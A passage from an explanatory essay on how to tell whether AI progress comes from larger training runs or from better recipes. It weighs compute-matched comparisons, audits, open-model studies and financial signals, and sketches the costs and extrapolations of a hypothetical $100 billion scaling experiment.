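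A model's test scores can improve much more than people's preference for it. GPT-4.5 scored much higher than GPT-4o in science and mathematics, but OpenAI's testers only modestly preferred it. Preference can also rise without a larger model, as when people preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with over a hundred times more parameters.

The task rule suits the $100 billion question better, because the gains people want repeated were models learning to do new kinds of task. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a separate kind. Adding three-digit, four-digit and five-digit numbers could count as one kind or three, and dividing tasks too finely could make a modest improvement look like a jump. Both sides should therefore agree on the list of kinds before anyone trains the models.

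### Cheaper evidence, from strongest to weakest

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought describes how a company could separate the effects of recipe and scale by comparing old and new recipes at old and new scales, using mostly data it already has. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 recipe, matching the newer model with that recipe would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The whole improvement is therefore worth a tenfold increase in compute, with a factor of about 3 from scale and 3.3 from the recipe.

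The company could also train the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the result matches a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the old recipe, so the new recipe is equivalent to 2.5 times the compute. That leaves a factor of 4 for scale. Measured in logarithms, scale accounts for 48% of the improvement by the first calculation and 60% by the second. The answers differ because the new recipe helps more in larger models, so part of the gain comes from recipe and scale together.

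Training the new recipe at the old scale would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Retraining the old recipe at the new scale would be better evidence than its curve, but few companies would pay for a large model with an outdated design. Davidson suspects that companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months and asks them to publish the data. Companies probably keep the results private because they would show competitors how efficient each recipe is.

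Raschka wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against compute instead of date. Each point would also need a label for its recipe, so that readers could separate the effect of more compute under the same recipe from the effect of better methods at the same compute. Such a plot could test gw's account of early 2026, in which OpenAI applied two years of research and a stock of new chips within a few months.

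This is weaker evidence than Davidson's comparison because companies seldom train two flagship models with the same recipe, and because it covers loss, not abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have the figures for their own models. Kaplan writes that laboratories rarely share even their losses, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Publishing the compute figures as well would also reveal how much OpenAI gets from each chip.

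In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss what additional data would help people interpret OpenAI's published loss curves. The most useful details for judging the effect of scale would be the end date of each pretraining run, the loss per character of text, results on text other than code, and the compute used for post-training. These would remove several doubts about the curves but would not isolate the effect of size.

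Companies could show such details to an auditor without publishing them. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. Even an auditor with access may not get a clear answer. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

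Some developers release open models in several sizes, trained with similar methods, which anyone can download and compare. These models are much smaller than the best closed ones, and the smaller models in a family may have learned from the output of larger ones, which would make size look less important than it is. Outsiders also have limited hardware. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the machine. But its code is public, so someone could add each model's training compute and estimate how much of the fall in loss came from scale.

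*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained each combination at small scale, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in models was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were nearly independent.

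These are well-controlled comparisons, but 10¹⁹ FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han give two reasons why the result may not carry over. Small models have little capacity and gain a lot from carefully filtered text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. And many changes to models mattered mainly because they kept large runs stable or made them fit in memory, benefits that don't show up in a small run. Outsiders could still repeat the experiment at a much larger scale. A run of 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute, would cost around $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

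### Why products, prices and spending can't decide it

A new product usually combines a larger training run with better data, new post-training and longer reasoning, and its developer chooses when to release it. A series of strong releases could therefore have several explanations. nostalgebraist and others attribute the same acceleration in Anthropic's models to different causes, and the trend line can't show which of them is right.

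Financial figures are even less direct evidence. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that revenue from frontier AI seems to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but that Anthropic's growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Todd also thinks the price of computing might be rising, as it would if algorithms were improving quickly while the supply of chips lagged. But a delay in chip deliveries would raise prices too. A model's price depends on its running costs, its developer's profit margin and its competitors, and a company can withdraw a very capable model because it is too expensive to serve.

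Total spending is misleading evidence because a company could spend $100 billion on computing in a year without training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If its models improved greatly, that would show what its whole research program could do with the money rather than what a larger training run with a fixed recipe could do.

### From the largest feasible run to $100 billion

The experiment's largest run would use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The bought hardware would offer about 3 times as much compute, and the rented run about 23 times. Under the original Chinchilla constants, loss would fall by 0.068 over the experiment's hundredfold range of compute, and by another 0.026 between its largest run and the rented run. Researchers would have checked the curve over two tenfold steps and would need to extend it by only 1.4 more to reach the rented run, which is far safer than extrapolating from the small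 runs of 2022.

The experiment would not test heavy repetition, but the rented run would have to go over 30 trillion tokens 16 times. To measure the effect of repetition, the developer could train another copy of the smallest model on 16 passes over 0.6 trillion tokens and compare it with the copy trained on 10 trillion fresh ones. That would cost another $42 million. The result might not hold for a larger model, which might memorize repeated text more readily.

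Abilities are harder to extrapolate than loss. In the invented example, the largest model gained 12 new kinds of task over two tenfold steps. At the same rate, a rented run that started from 10²⁶ FLOP would gain about 17, which is between one and two capability jumps. But there is no good reason to expect a constant rate, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

Investors would learn more from a success than from a failure. If scale alone produced a jump within the experiment, that would disprove the claim that it no longer can. If it produced none, the next increase in scale might still bring one, just as PaLM beat chance on the Word in Context test after GPT-3 had failed to.
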